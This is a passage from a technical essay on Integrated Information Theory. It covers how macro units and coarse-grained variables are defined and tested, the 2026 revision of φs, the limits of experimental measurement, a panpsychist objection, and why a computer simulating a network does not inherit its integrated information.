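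This would help with D, because the future that begins in a differs from the one that begins in b. But Barrett and colleagues object that part of the calculation still needs a distribution over histories. To calculate integration, we have to work out how one part behaves when its input from another part is random. Suppose a unit responds to D and we want to cut that connection. We can make D equally likely to be 0 or 1, but a D of 0 could still mean a or b, which lead to different futures. A distribution over D's present values doesn't determine which one follows, however much of the future we include.

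Barrett and Mediano suspect the only solution may be to define phi from the structure of a system's instantaneous state, with no reference to past or future states. That would be a large change for a theory that defines existence as the power to cause and be caused.

### How far a complete micro table helps

I think the way Marshall and colleagues construct coarse variables already provides the better reply. They start from a complete table for the micro units, which has no memory by assumption, and derive the coarse table from it in four steps, rather than estimating a coarse variable's probabilities from its own past behavior.

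For the three-state cycle, equal weighting assigns a and b a probability of one half each when D is 0, so D has an even chance of staying at 0 on the next step. This calculation requires no assumption about D's history. So if a finite, memoryless micro level exists, a coarse variable's memory doesn't leave φs undefined.

The complete table can also correct transition probabilities estimated from the recording. In the recording, a 1 is always followed by a 0, which gives D in state 1 a φs of 0.415 under the 2023 definition. But in the two-unit version, D is X, which only copies Y. If Y is equally likely to be on or off, X is equally likely to be on or off next, whatever its current state. The recording doesn't show this because the cycle never enters the state in which both units are on. X has no effect on its own next state, so X alone has a φs of zero.

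The coarse table can still give wrong predictions over more than one update, as it does for D over two. That would be a serious flaw in a forecasting model, but it matters less for IIT, which is concerned with what a system's present state does over one update. IIT also lets a coarse unit's state depend on several successive micro states, but this can't supply the missing memory for D, because a unit may have only two states. D's last two values can be (1, 0), (0, 0) or (0, 1), so at least two of these pairs would have to be merged.

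Under the two-state rule, a continuous variable such as membrane voltage isn't a unit, but a binary variable for whether the voltage is above −50 millivolts might be. This prevents anyone from inflating phi by dividing the voltage into more and more bins. In principle, IIT also determines the threshold, by selecting the one that gives the highest φs for the whole system. Whether a highest value exists when matter can be divided into ever more units is still an open question.

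All of this depends on the micro level being as IIT describes it. Barrett and colleagues point out that the most successful theories in fundamental physics use continuous fields that change in continuous time, not two-state units that update in steps. They suggest reformulating IIT in terms of fields. They also note that researchers have computed phi only for toy systems, never for a realistic model of a physical system. So the complete micro table answers the objection for systems that come with one, like small simulated networks, but not for a brain, where nobody has the table or knows whether one of the right kind exists.

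### What a limited number of experiments can establish

Even when the units have two states and no memory, and experimenters can set every unit, an experiment has only a finite number of trials. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) study how much such experiments can establish about φs. They use networks of four and five units, which are small enough to calculate everything exactly, and their version of φs includes the 2026 revision. They take the listed units as given and do not search for competing systems or grains, so finding a complex in practice would be harder than their results suggest.

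They first prove that behavior alone can be useless as evidence of φs. One of their networks has four units that each read the other three and turn on when an odd number of them are on, with reliabilities between 0.78 and 0.85. Another is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it. If someone sets the first unit and reads an output two steps later, the output matches the input with probability 0.578 in both networks. Nobody can tell the networks apart by repeating this trial, but φs is 0.28 for the first and zero for the chain. They also prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart that matches its behavior in this way.

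Critics of IIT have used such twins to argue that no experiment could test the theory. He and colleagues reply that the twins match only at a particular delay or for a particular recording. In their example, recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units reaches the same odds in about 4. This shows that φs is measurable when one can record the interior units, but not that the network with the higher φs is conscious, which the critics doubt.

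Recording most of a system's units may not be enough to determine its φs. When He and colleagues leave one of four units unrecorded, its reliability has no effect on what the other three do one step later. For one choice of the recorded units' reliabilities, the same data fit every φs that the hidden unit could produce, from 0 to 1.13. Any valid 95% interval for φs must then be at least 1.02 wide on average, and the largest φs that a four-unit system can have is 1.21. This is close to the worst case, because it requires all four units to be exactly equally reliable. In their examples with unequal reliabilities, this minimum is around 0.3.

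With two hidden units out of five, longer recordings don't help either. A unit's fidelity is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is its reliability, so a coin flip has a fidelity of 0 and a perfect unit has 1. In networks where every unit reads all the others in this odd-or-even way, recordings that start from a known state depend on the hidden units' fidelities only through their product. Hidden units with fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 therefore produce the same recordings as hidden units with 0.50 and 0.64, although φs can differ. Setting one hidden unit once distinguishes the two cases.

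A further difficulty comes from the definition of φs, and it remains even if the experimenter can record and set everything. φs selects a cut by its loss *per connection* but then reports that cut's *total* loss. In the pair that swaps states with probability 0.95, two cuts tied and the tie rule gave 1.67. If one of the units is even slightly less reliable than the other, the tie disappears and φs under the 2023 formula drops to about 0.84. (The 2026 revision caps both values at about 0.15, so this particular jump disappears.)

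The revision does not remove such jumps in general. He and colleagues describe a four-unit network in which every unit has a reliability of about 0.822 and φs is 1.13. Lowering one unit's reliability by any amount, however small, reduces φs to 0.33. They also searched 400 random networks and found 849 jumps, nearly all of which changed φs by 25% to 100%. So the jumps are common and don't require the perfect symmetry of the example.

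This means an accurate model of a network can still give the wrong φs. He and colleagues fitted models to as many as 262,144 transitions produced by intervention. The models predicted almost perfectly, but φs was still off by more than 20% in 1% of fits.

It also means that a claim can be true by a wide margin and still take many trials to establish. For example, φs is about 0.89 in a network near one of these jumps, but the number of trials needed to show that it is above 0.5 depends on how close the network's reliabilities are to the jump. Halving that distance roughly quadruples the number of trials, although φs hardly changes. Across 6,000 simulated networks where a claim of this kind was true by at least 0.13, the 1% that needed the most trials required at least 880 times as many as the median.

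He and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether φs is at least a given value, rather than measuring it exactly. In the network with four equal reliabilities, direct estimates were wrong by 0.80 when they fell on the wrong side of the jump. But 65,536 transitions were enough to establish that φs was above 0.31 in every simulated dataset, whichever side of the jump the network was on.

Stronger claims require more transitions, and the number depends on what the experimenter already knows. The table for four units contains 64 probabilities, one for each unit in each of 16 starting states. When all 64 were unknown, establishing that φs was above 1.004 took about 7.5 million transitions. When the experimenter already knew the wiring and each unit's rule, and only the four reliabilities were unknown, a test designed for that claim took a median of about 39,000 transitions.

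## Testing a coarse-grained variable as a macro unit

When a variable such as "at least three of these five neurons are firing" replaces the five neurons in a model, it no longer duplicates their causal power. IIT may count it as a macro unit, depending on how the neurons affect one another. Five neurons with no connections between them can't form a unit, however well the variable predicts behavior.

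### The conditions on a macro unit

To define a macro unit, one chooses its constituents, the number of micro time steps it spans, and the mapping that turns the constituents' states into a single state. One can also assign it background units that carry its effects to other units. Marshall and colleagues set four conditions on the result:

1. It has exactly two states.
2. Its constituents, taken as a system of their own, have a φs above zero.
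3. That φs is higher than the φs of any system that one could build from within the same constituents.
4. It shares no constituents and no assigned background units with any other unit in the system.

The first condition means that an average over 100 neurons, which can take 101 values, must be reduced to two values by a threshold before it can be a unit. Much as with micro units, the reason is that extra states could contain causal power that cuts between units can't affect.

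The second and third conditions concern the φs of the constituents at their finer grain. The φs of the macro unit is a separate value and can be far higher.

Marshall and colleagues illustrate these two conditions with four micro units arranged in a square, all off. Each has a 0.05 chance of being on at the next step. This chance rises by 0.6 if the unit's horizontal neighbor is on, and by 0.05 if the unit itself is already on. Vertical neighbors aren't connected. Each unit alone has a φs of 0.024, but each vertical pair has a φs of 0, so a vertical pair isn't integrated and can't be a macro unit.

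Adding a weak vertical connection that raises the chance by 0.01 gives each vertical pair a φs of 0.005. This satisfies the second condition but not the third, because either member alone still has a higher φs. If the connection raises the chance by 0.25 instead, the pair has a higher φs than either member and can be considered as a macro unit.

A unit only needs a higher φs than the systems inside it. A complex needs a higher φs than every system that overlaps it, including larger ones. If units had to meet that requirement too, a unit couldn't be part of a system with a higher φs than its own. IIT picks the units that maximize the φs of the whole complex, so it doesn't matter whether each unit also has the highest φs among its neighbors.

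The fourth condition prevents double counting. A micro unit can't belong to two macro units, carry the effects of two macro units, or belong to one while carrying the effects of another. The part about background units matters only when a macro unit spans several micro steps, because an effect can't pass through an intermediary in a single step.

Macro units can be constituents of larger macro units, and the units of one system can have different grains. A complex might in principle contain both single neurons and groups of neurons. Even if a system of macro units meets all four conditions, it isn't a complex if an overlapping system has higher phi.

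### From the micro table to the macro table

Calculating φs for macro units requires their transition table, which Marshall and colleagues build in four steps. They argue that simply running the micro table forward and translating the results into macro states would include some micro-level causal power in the macro table.

The first step replaces some connections with noise. Suppose A affects B, B affects C, and the three belong to different macro units. Over two micro steps, A affects C through B. Counting this as an effect of the first macro unit on the third would count B's causal power twice, because B already belongs to the second. So the calculation of the next state of C's macro unit replaces B's inputs with noise. Similarly, a background unit keeps its inputs from the macro unit it is assigned to and from other background units assigned to that macro unit, but noise replaces its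 other inputs.

Next, one multiplies the one-step probabilities to get the probability of every sequence of micro states over the macro time step.

The third step handles the background units as at the micro level, except that they can change during the macro step instead of staying frozen.

The final step is to translate the sequences into macro states using the mapping. Setting a coarse unit to a chosen state now means giving equal weight to every sequence that corresponds to that state. Each macro unit gets its own probabilities, and multiplying these across units gives the table for the whole system.

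After this, the analysis no longer uses the micro level. The φs calculation treats a macro unit's two states as equally likely, even if one corresponds to three micro states and the other to only one.

### Two units that become one

The smallest example in *Intrinsic units* has two micro units, A and B, both off, with nothing outside them. Each is likely to turn on only if both are already on:

| Present state | Chance that A is on next | Chance that B is on next |
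|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only A on | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Only B on | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Both on | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A alone has a φs of zero because, when B is a background unit that is off, A has a 0.05 chance of being on next whether or not it is on now. The same is true of B. The pair has a φs of 0.005, which is small but higher than either member's, so it qualifies as the basis for a macro unit.

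Suppose the macro unit is on when both A and B are on, and off otherwise. Its time step is one micro step, so only the last of the four steps has any effect. The macro unit is off in three micro states. The chance that both units are on at the next step is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 if both are off now, and 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.0030 if exactly one is on. The average over the three states is 0.0028, so the macro unit stays off with probability 0.9972. If it is on, both units stay on with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so it turns off with probability 0.0975.

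The rest is the calculation for a single unit. The average chance of being off next is (0.9972 + 0.0975) / 2 = 0.5473, which gives an effect value of

0.9972 × log₂ (0.9972 / 0.5473) = 0.863

If the macro unit is off now, it was off one step earlier with probability 0.9972 / (0.9972 + 0.0975) = 0.911. The cause value is therefore

0.911 × log₂ (0.9972 / 0.5473) = 0.788

φs is the smaller value, 0.788, which matches the published result. It is more than 150 times the φs of the two micro units.

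This pair has 14 possible mappings, which form seven groupings because swapping the labels "on" and "off" does not change φs. Marshall and colleagues tested all 14 but reported a value only for the best one. The other values below follow from their probabilities by the same arithmetic, but do not appear in their paper.

| The macro unit is on when | φs, 2023 formula |
|---|---|
| Both A and B are on | 0.788 (published) |
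| A is on (or, in another mapping, B is on) | 0.253 |
| At least one of them is on | 0.162 |
| Exactly one of them is on | 0.004 |
| Only A is on (or, in another mapping, only B is on) | 0.001 |

The same two units in the same state can thus have a macro φs from 0.001 to 0.788, so a value for a coarse-grained variable means little without its mapping. "Exactly one is on" has a low value because its current state barely helps predict its next state. The chance that exactly one unit will be on next is 0.104 if exactly one is on now, and 0.095 if not.

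The second row is stranger, because A has a φs of zero as a unit by itself, but a macro unit that contains both A and B and simply takes A's state has a φs of 0.253. B is background when A is the unit, so it stays off, but it is a constituent of the macro unit, so the calculation has it on half the time. When B is on, A's state matters a great deal.

Much of the increase from 0.005 to 0.788 comes from removing the integration test inside the pair. Before any cut, the two micro units have an intrinsic information of 0.14. But while both are off, cutting the connections between them makes little difference, so their φs is only 0.005. A single macro unit has no parts to cut, so it keeps all its intrinsic information. The second and third conditions are meant to ensure that skipping the test is justified.

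The conditions require only that constituents be more integrated than anything inside them, which is a low bar in this example. The pair qualifies only because an off unit is slightly more likely to turn on if its neighbor is on, with a chance of 0.06 instead of 0.05. Without that difference, the pair's φs in this state would be zero and it couldn't be a macro unit, although the arithmetic for "both on" would still give 0.788. An experimenter would need roughly 4,000 trials from each of two starting states to detect such a difference at two standard errors. The vertical pair in the square also had a φs of 0.005, but it failed because its members had higher values.

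### Averaging and black-boxing

In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi used effective information to argue that a coarse description can have more causal power than a fine one. Hoel and colleagues extended the result to integrated information in 2016. In both papers, they formed macro units by averaging over similar elements, which they called coarse-graining. A coarse-grained variable depends only on how many of its constituents are on, so it has the same value when only A is on as when only B is on.

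Marshall and colleagues give an example with four micro units, grouped into two pairs and all currently off. Each unit has a 0.05 chance of being on at the next step. This chance rises by 0.01 if the unit is already on, by 0.1 if its partner is on, and by 0.8 if both units of the other pair are on. Each pair has a φs of 0.044, higher than the 0.004 of a single unit and the 0.020 of all four together. Each pair therefore qualifies as a macro unit, but the four units together do not.

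If each macro unit is on when both its constituents are on, the two macro units roughly copy each other, and the system has a φs of 1.004. Coarse-graining helps here because it reduces noise. When all the units are off, a single micro unit turns on 5% of the time, but a macro unit turns on less than 1% of the time because both its constituents must turn on at once. Coarse-graining can also reduce degeneracy, where several different past states lead to the same present state.

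Averaging suits elements that all do roughly the same job, but it works badly for something like a neuron, whose many kinds of molecules have specialized roles. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, therefore introduced black boxes, macro elements that take the state of one output element at a particular moment and hide everything else inside. "A is on" in the table above is a small example. A neuron treated as a black box has inputs at its synapses and an output, either a spike or no spike, at the base of its axon.

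The 2026 example of black-boxing has eight micro units, all on, in two mirror-image halves. In the left half, units A and B each copy G, the right half's output unit. C, the left half's output unit, turns on if A or B is on. A fourth unit, D, takes input from the other three and weakly affects A and B. A signal therefore takes two micro steps to get from one output unit to the other. Each half has a φs of 0.030, more than any smaller system within it, and no system of micro units has more than 0.135. When each half becomes a macro unit that spans two micro steps and takes its state from its output unit, the system of two macro units has a φs of 1.118.

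The same eight units averaged over one step would probably have a much lower φs, because A and B are still relaying the signal and C has yet to respond. So a low φs for a group's average activity does not rule out the group as a macro unit, since it may need a different mapping or a longer time step.

Black-boxing can also increase integration without reducing noise. The 2018 paper by Marshall and colleagues describes three XOR gates that receive input from one another through relay elements, nine micro elements in all. Under version 3.0 of the theory, Φ is 0.25 for the nine elements and 1.875 when each gate and its two relays form one macro element. In the micro system, a cut can damage the causes and effects of one gate without affecting the others. In the macro system, overlapping pairs of gates act jointly, so every cut damages all of them.

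That paper still tested integration by cutting between micro elements, even inside a black box, which made it impossible to assemble an integrated system from unconnected parts. But Marshall and colleagues came to see this approach as inconsistent, because a system that exists for itself as a set of macro units shouldn't depend on cuts inside those units. In the 2026 framework, all cuts fall between macro units, and each unit has to pass its own test first. The older and newer values aren't directly comparable because they come from different measures and from cuts in different places.

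### Why nobody can check every mapping

Over τ time steps, *n* constituents with two states each can go through 2^(τn) different sequences of states. A mapping labels each sequence "on" or "off", and two of the possible labelings are useless because they give every sequence the same label. That leaves

2^(2^(τn)) − 2

mappings for a single macro unit.

| Constituents | Time steps | Possible mappings |
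|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 2 | 65,534 |
| 3 | 2 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 4 | 2 | about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |

The last row describes each half of the black-boxing example. Marshall and colleagues chose one plausible mapping for each half and don't claim that it is the best. The same is true of their coarse-graining example. In both cases, they conclude only that the highest φs is at least as high as the value they found, which shows that the best grain isn't the micro grain but doesn't identify the complex.

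The search has to cover groupings, outputs and time steps as well as mappings. Marshall and colleagues applied black-boxing to a model of cell division in yeast and found 4,140 ways to group its eight elements, not counting the choices of outputs and time steps. The search also has to proceed in layers, because whether a macro unit is admissible depends on which systems inside it have the highest φs, and those systems may contain macro units of their own.

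Building a macro unit in layers can reduce the number of mappings to search. A direct search over four micro units involves 65,534 mappings. If the four units form two pairs first, there are 14 mappings for each pair and 14 ways to combine the pairs, which makes 2,744 (14 × 14 × 14). But the layered route is valid only if the pairs have higher φ values than the micro units, however much searching it saves.

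Marshall and colleagues conjecture that layers of this kind are what allow large systems to have a high φs. A large system of fine units tends to have weak points where a cut makes little difference, while a few coarse units can be highly reliable and well connected. They offer the framework only as a guide to likely units in a real brain. Someone who reports phi for an averaged brain signal can therefore say that a particular mapping gives a particular value. To say that the average is the right unit, they would need evidence about its constituents and a reason to think that no better mapping exists.

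### How the 2026 revision changes the best mapping

The φs values so far in this section use the 2023 formula. Mayner and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Intrinsic units*, published their revision in the same month as that paper. Under the revision, φs can't exceed −log₂ of the probability of the cause or effect state that the system specifies. They call this cap intrinsic differentiation. It is calculated for that one state, whereas entropy averages over all possible states.

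For the pair of AND-like units, the cap lowers the φs of the "both on" macro unit from 0.788 to 0.004, just below the 0.005 of the two micro units. The cap is this low because the macro unit stays off with probability 0.9972, and −log₂ 0.9972 is about 0.004.

Mayner and colleagues recalculate this example with different amounts of noise, where *p* is now the chance that a unit turns on when both are off. They report that the macro unit has the higher φs only when *p* is above 0.096. (A hand calculation from their formulas gives a lower crossover, at about 0.057, but the micro units have the higher φs at the original 0.05 either way.) They conclude that a macro grain can still have the highest φs, depending on how deterministic the system is.

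However, they keep the "both on" mapping throughout, whereas IIT selects the mapping with the highest φs, which is no longer "both on" under the revised definition. At *p* = 0.05, the same arithmetic gives 0.148 for "at least one is on" and 0.082 for "A is on", both far above 0.005. So the pair is still better treated as one macro unit than as two micro units, but the variable representing it is now an OR instead of an AND.

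The same thing happens in the coarse-graining example. Calculated from the published probabilities, its φs falls from 1.004 to 0.020 under the revision, below the 0.044 of each micro pair. If both macro units use the mapping "at least one is on", φs is 0.207. These numbers come from small examples in a single state, but they show that a mapping chosen under the 2023 formula needs to be checked again under the new one.

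In both examples the revision favors the mapping whose present state is less stable. A macro unit that will almost certainly stay in its present state has almost no alternatives. A macro unit can have alternatives without randomness at the micro level. Mayner and colleagues list several sources: randomness inherited from its constituents, changes in the background during its time step, and uncertainty about which micro state it is in. D's alternatives come from the last source, even though its three-state cycle is deterministic.

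The revision also affects longer time steps. Marshall and colleagues argue that a single micro unit can never have a higher φs at a coarser time step, because the noise from each step accumulates and lowers it. This holds under the 2023 formula, but under the revision some extra noise can raise φs, as it did for the unit that keeps its state 95% of the time.

Larger systems can better satisfy both requirements. Mayner and colleagues consider a system of *n* units that goes to one particular state with probability *p* and to each of the others with equal probability. For three units, intrinsic information is highest when *p* is 1/2, where it equals 1 ibit. For ten units, the best *p* is 1/4, which gives 2 ibits. A probability of 1/4 is high relative to the other 1,023 states, each of which has a probability below 0.001.

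The cap that intrinsic differentiation places on φs doesn't always explain why a network splits. In a six-unit network that Mayner and colleagues take from earlier work, the parameter K controls how deterministic the units are. All six units form a complex when K is above about 0.775, and the network splits into pairs below that. Intrinsic differentiation limits φs only when K is above about 2.839, so it doesn't cause the split.

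### What happens below the chosen grain

In IIT, once a complex and its units are identified, finer details affect the experience only if they change a unit's state. Marshall and colleagues conclude that if two patterns of firing in the brain correspond to the same macro states, the experience is the same, even if the patterns have different effects on the rest of the brain. They suggest that if the units were minicolumns (narrow columns of neurons in the cortex), the relevant time step might be about 30 milliseconds.

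The philosopher Mørch argues in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?* that this conflicts with Russellian panpsychism, which might otherwise seem to fit well with IIT. Russellian panpsychism holds that physics describes only how things relate to one another, and that experience is what these things are like in themselves. On this view, any difference in physical structure has to rest on a difference in experience somewhere.

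Suppose one brain consists of ordinary neurons and another of silicon parts that behave identically at the grain of neurons. If phi is highest at that grain, IIT implies that the two brains have the same experience. But they differ physically at finer grains, so a Russellian panpsychist needs some other experience to account for the difference. The neurons' own experiences could account for it, but under IIT's exclusion postulate, neurons have none while they are part of a larger complex. Mørch calls this the coarse-graining problem.

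She rejects the simplest solutions. Dropping exclusion would imply that nations and galaxies are conscious, along with countless overlapping parts of every brain. Always calculating phi over fundamental particles would, she expects, give individual neurons or molecules more phi than the brain, so they would be conscious in its place.

Her first proposal is to apply exclusion separately at each grain. Consciousness would exist at the finest grain, and also at any coarser grain where phi is higher than at every grain below it. This would make it easier for a coarse variable to matter. Marshall and colleagues analyze a network of 55 logic gates that has a Φ of 0.453 at the micro level, 0.080 when the gates form 20 black boxes, and 2.333 when they form five. Under current IIT, only the five-box system could be conscious. Under the modified rule, the 55 gates would qualify too, but the 20 boxes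 would not.

But a uniform patch of green in someone's experience would then consist of many tiny experiences that aren't green, which seems to contradict the idea that an experience is just as it appears. In a published exchange with Mørch, Torin Alter replies that an experience can have more to it than appears without the appearance being wrong, just as water has a chemical structure that nobody sees. Mørch answers that this can't explain *uniform* green, since looking uniform means appearing to have no parts. Luke Roelofs doubts that uniformity is part of how green appears. People may fail to notice any parts, which isn't the same as noticing that there are none.

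Mørch's second proposal keeps exclusion but lets the finer grains affect the quality of an experience. The silicon brain would have an experience with the same structure as the ordinary brain's, but with different qualities, such as colors that humans can't imagine. φs would still determine which system is conscious, but the macro units' causes and effects would no longer fully determine what its experience is like. Mørch admits that the link between the finer grains and quality would be mysterious.

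Roelofs also questions whether panpsychists should want IIT's rule about grain. The laws of physics apply at every scale, so a law that picks out the scale with the highest phi would be unlike any of them. He thinks panpsychists, who already accept conscious particles, have little reason to object to conscious nations. Mørch replies that exclusion gives a simple explanation of dreamless sleep, when the brain's phi is low but not zero. Under this rule, if the phi of the whole brain falls below that of its parts, the person's consciousness disappears. No one can measure phi precisely enough to know whether it falls that far.

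After Alter asked what she meant by "intrinsic", Mørch accepted that her argument rests mainly on what Russellian panpsychists believe about mental causation, and less on general theories of causation. The argument is therefore a problem for people who want to combine IIT with Russellian panpsychism, not an inconsistency within IIT. It has less force against Marshall and colleagues, who identify a physical system with its transition table and so deny that its causal relations need any further basis.

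## Judging variables inside a computer program

Suppose a game stores a character's mood as a flag, either hostile or calm, that keeps its value from one frame to the next 95% of the time. Treating the flag as a unit gives a φs of 0.880 ibits, the same as for any unit this persistent, or 0.074 under the 2026 revision. If the flag changes only once in a thousand frames, φs is 0.998 ibits, or 0.0014 under the revision.

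A flag that records whether the game's music is on gets the same numbers if it is equally stable, and a program with a thousand such flags has a thousand positive values, so a positive value is easy to get. It means something within IIT only if the flag is a unit, which depends on what physically holds the flag's value and what carries its influence to other variables.

### What holds the flag

Computers usually handle memory in groups of eight bits, called bytes, so many programs give a yes-or-no flag a whole byte. By a common convention, zero means "calm" and any of the other 255 values means "hostile". The flag is then a coarse variable over eight memory cells, so it has to pass the tests for a macro unit. It fails because the cells in a byte don't affect one another.

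A programmer can avoid this by packing the flag into a single bit, which one memory cell holds. But whether that cell maintains its own value depends on the type of memory, even when the program is the same. In static memory, which processors use for their small, fast stores, a cell is a loop of two elements that keep each other in their current state. In dynamic memory, which makes up most of a computer's main memory, a cell is a tiny capacitor that leaks, so a circuit shared with many other cells has to regularly read the charge and restore it.

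The processor also copies the flag into its registers to work on it, and the operating system may move it to a different part of memory while the game is running. "Mood" refers to whichever cells hold the value at the moment, but IIT assigns phi to a definite set of physical units.

### What carries its influence

When a hostile character in a game draws its weapon, the processor reads the memory cell that holds "mood", tests the value and writes the result into the cell that holds "weapon". No wire runs from one cell to the other. A 3-gigahertz processor running the game at 60 frames per second has 50 million clock cycles per frame, and it uses the same circuits to carry the influence of every other variable.

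This conflicts with IIT's rule that macro units can't share constituents or the background units that carry their effects. Suppose three flags, for mood, weapon and alertness, each depend on the other two, and one processor does all the work. The conditions in *Intrinsic units* leave four places to put the processor:

| Where the processor goes | What happens to the flags |
|---|---|
| Inside mood's macro unit | Weapon and alertness can affect each other only through mood's unit, and the calculation replaces that route with noise |
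| In the background, assigned to mood | It carries only mood's influence, so nothing flows back to mood and the three flags have a φs of zero |
| In the background, assigned to no flag | It carries no flag's influence, so the flags are unconnected |
| In one macro unit with all three flags | The three flags are no longer separate units |

None of these gives three units that affect one another as the program's rules describe. A phi value calculated from those rules applies to a machine in which each flag is wired directly to the others, not to the computer running the game.

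### A four-unit system and a computer that simulates it

The most detailed study of this problem is *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, by Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024, revised 2025). They designed two hypothetical systems made of simple on-off units. One is a network of four units, called P, Q, R and S. The other is a small stored-program computer that simulates the network exactly.

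*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by four of the original authors, describes the computer, which has 117 units. Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the present state of the simulation. Other registers hold the program, which is PQRS's encoded transition table. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among its inputs, combines the state with the table to work out the next state. Buffer units hold the next state until a clock lets the data registers change. The computer takes eight updates to simulate each step of PQRS, and the two systems go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

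A 117-unit system has about 1.7 × 10³⁵ possible states, so nobody could write out its full transition table. Marshall and colleagues explain that the analysis is still manageable because the computer's bottlenecks allow shortcuts that a densely connected system would not.

The four units of PQRS form a single complex. The computer as a whole has a φs of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes. The result holds across the system's states.

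| | PQRS | The computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per step of PQRS | 1 | 8 |
| Complexes | 1, containing all four units | 24, each a small part of the machine |
| Φ | 391.25 ibits | At most 6 ibits in each complex |

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a long review of theories of AI consciousness, contrasts the figure of 391.25 with a Φ of "less than 6" for the computer. The computer as a whole isn't a complex, so it has no Φ, although the review's wording reads as though it had one value. Adding up the 24 values, which IIT doesn't permit, would still give at most 144.

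PQRS also shows how easily someone could calculate the wrong phi for a program. An experimenter could set the four data registers to each of their 16 combinations at the start of a cycle, wait eight updates and record the result. Because the simulation is exact, she would get PQRS's own transition table, and software for calculating phi would return PQRS's Φ of 391.25. Every number in her table would come from intervening on a real machine, but the result would still be invalid under IIT because the registers affect one another only through components that aren't part of any register.

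### Why larger groupings do not recover PQRS

Marshall and colleagues also consider macro units, which treat components such as logic gates, registers or processing units as black boxes, because the micro level isn't the natural level for describing a computer. They report that the computer still doesn't reproduce PQRS's cause-effect structure, because its intrinsic units don't correspond to the functions it performs and because bottlenecks, central components through which causal interactions have to pass, prevent any complex from having a high Φ.

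This claim has to rest on the computer's structure, because there are too many possible groupings to try them all. A macro unit made of just four of the 117 units, over the eight updates that one simulated step takes, has 2^(2³²) − 2 possible mappings, a number with about 1.3 billion digits. The claim is therefore only as strong as the argument that no mapping could get around a bottleneck.

In this computer, the multiplexer is the obvious bottleneck, because the next state of every data register passes through it. The table for the three flags applies directly to the multiplexer. If the multiplexer belongs to P′'s macro unit, Q′ can no longer affect R′ in its own right. If it stays in the background, it can carry the influence of at most one register.

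In an ordinary computer, the clock affects everything else but ticks regardless of the data, so any system that contains both the clock and the data has a φs of zero. But a clock doesn't need to carry one register's influence to another. If each register had its own processing circuit and they shared only a clock, the clock could be a background unit, and the no-sharing rule would not obviously prevent the registers from being units. The shared processor therefore seems to be the main reason the registers can't be units. This is an inference from the layout and the rules, and a redesigned computer would still need to pass the other tests.

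### How general the result is

Findlay and colleagues claim that their conclusion does not depend on the function being simulated. To support this, they replaced PQRS with WXYZ, another four-unit network, whose units follow Rule 110. This rule updates each cell in a row based on its own state and the states of its two neighbors. A long enough row of such cells can carry out any computation, although four cells are far too few. The new network's cause-effect structure was very different from that of PQRS, while the computer's structure stayed simple and changed little.

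According to Marshall and colleagues, the design can in principle grow to any size and simulate any system to any precision, and the features that break it up persist at every scale. Findlay and colleagues extend the claim to human brains more cautiously, writing in their abstract that a computer could simulate our behavior without our experience, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain".

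The result covers the von Neumann architecture, in which a processor fetches instructions and data from memory and works through them. Real processors have many cores, and graphics chips have thousands of arithmetic circuits working in parallel. Each circuit still serves many variables in turn, so the bottleneck argument probably applies to them too, but this extends an argument about 117 units to billions of transistors without a calculation at that scale.

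The change in IIT's definition creates a more serious limitation. PQRS is deterministic, so under the 2026 revision its φs is zero at the micro grain. It would then not be a complex at that grain, and its 391.25 would no longer represent any consciousness. The example would no longer contrast a rich original with a poor copy, though the bottleneck problem remains. Marshall and colleagues seem aware of this, since they propose adding randomness to both the simulated system and the simulator in future work.

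*AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 work by philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, describes IIT as potentially very liberal about machines, allowing that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious. Under the 2023 formula, a follower of strong IIT would have to grant a tiny amount of consciousness to each of the 24 small complexes. But these complexes are pieces of hardware, and their structure hardly changes when the computer runs a different program. There is no reason to think that anything they might experience is the mood of a game character or the thoughts of a simulated brain.

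### Simulated networks and real hardware

Under IIT, the variables of a simulated network don't inherit the phi of the network they simulate. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, compare a simulated brain to a simulated star. A real star's mass bends space-time, but simulating the star doesn't bend space-time around the computer. They add that the computer is as real as the brain, so it has its own causal powers, which the theory can assess.

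The star comparison works only if consciousness is like mass. A simulated calculator really adds, and a simulated game of chess is a game of chess, because adding and playing chess only require following the right rules. IIT and its functionalist opponents disagree about whether consciousness is like mass or like arithmetic, so the comparison illustrates IIT's position without supporting it.

Tononi and Koch also argued that digital computers should have very low Φ because each transistor's next state depends on only a tiny part of the system, according to Murray Shanahan's summary in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015). This can't be the full explanation, because IIT assigns large grids a high Φ even though each element responds to only a few neighbors. The shared routes in the PQRS computer are a better explanation.

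IIT allows for consciousness in silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) holds that a physical computer would probably break up into many parts whatever software it ran, but that an artificial brain with a causal structure like a natural one's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Chandaria and colleagues describe IIT as functionalist in a broad sense because it holds that two systems with the same cause-effect structure have the same experience, whatever they are made of.

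The same program could therefore have different values on different hardware. For example, the pair of units that swap states keeps its φs if an engineer builds it from two elements wired directly to each other. If a programmer writes the same rule as a loop that updates two variables, that φs describes the rule but not any pair of units in the computer. One would have to analyze the computer itself to get a value that counts within IIT.

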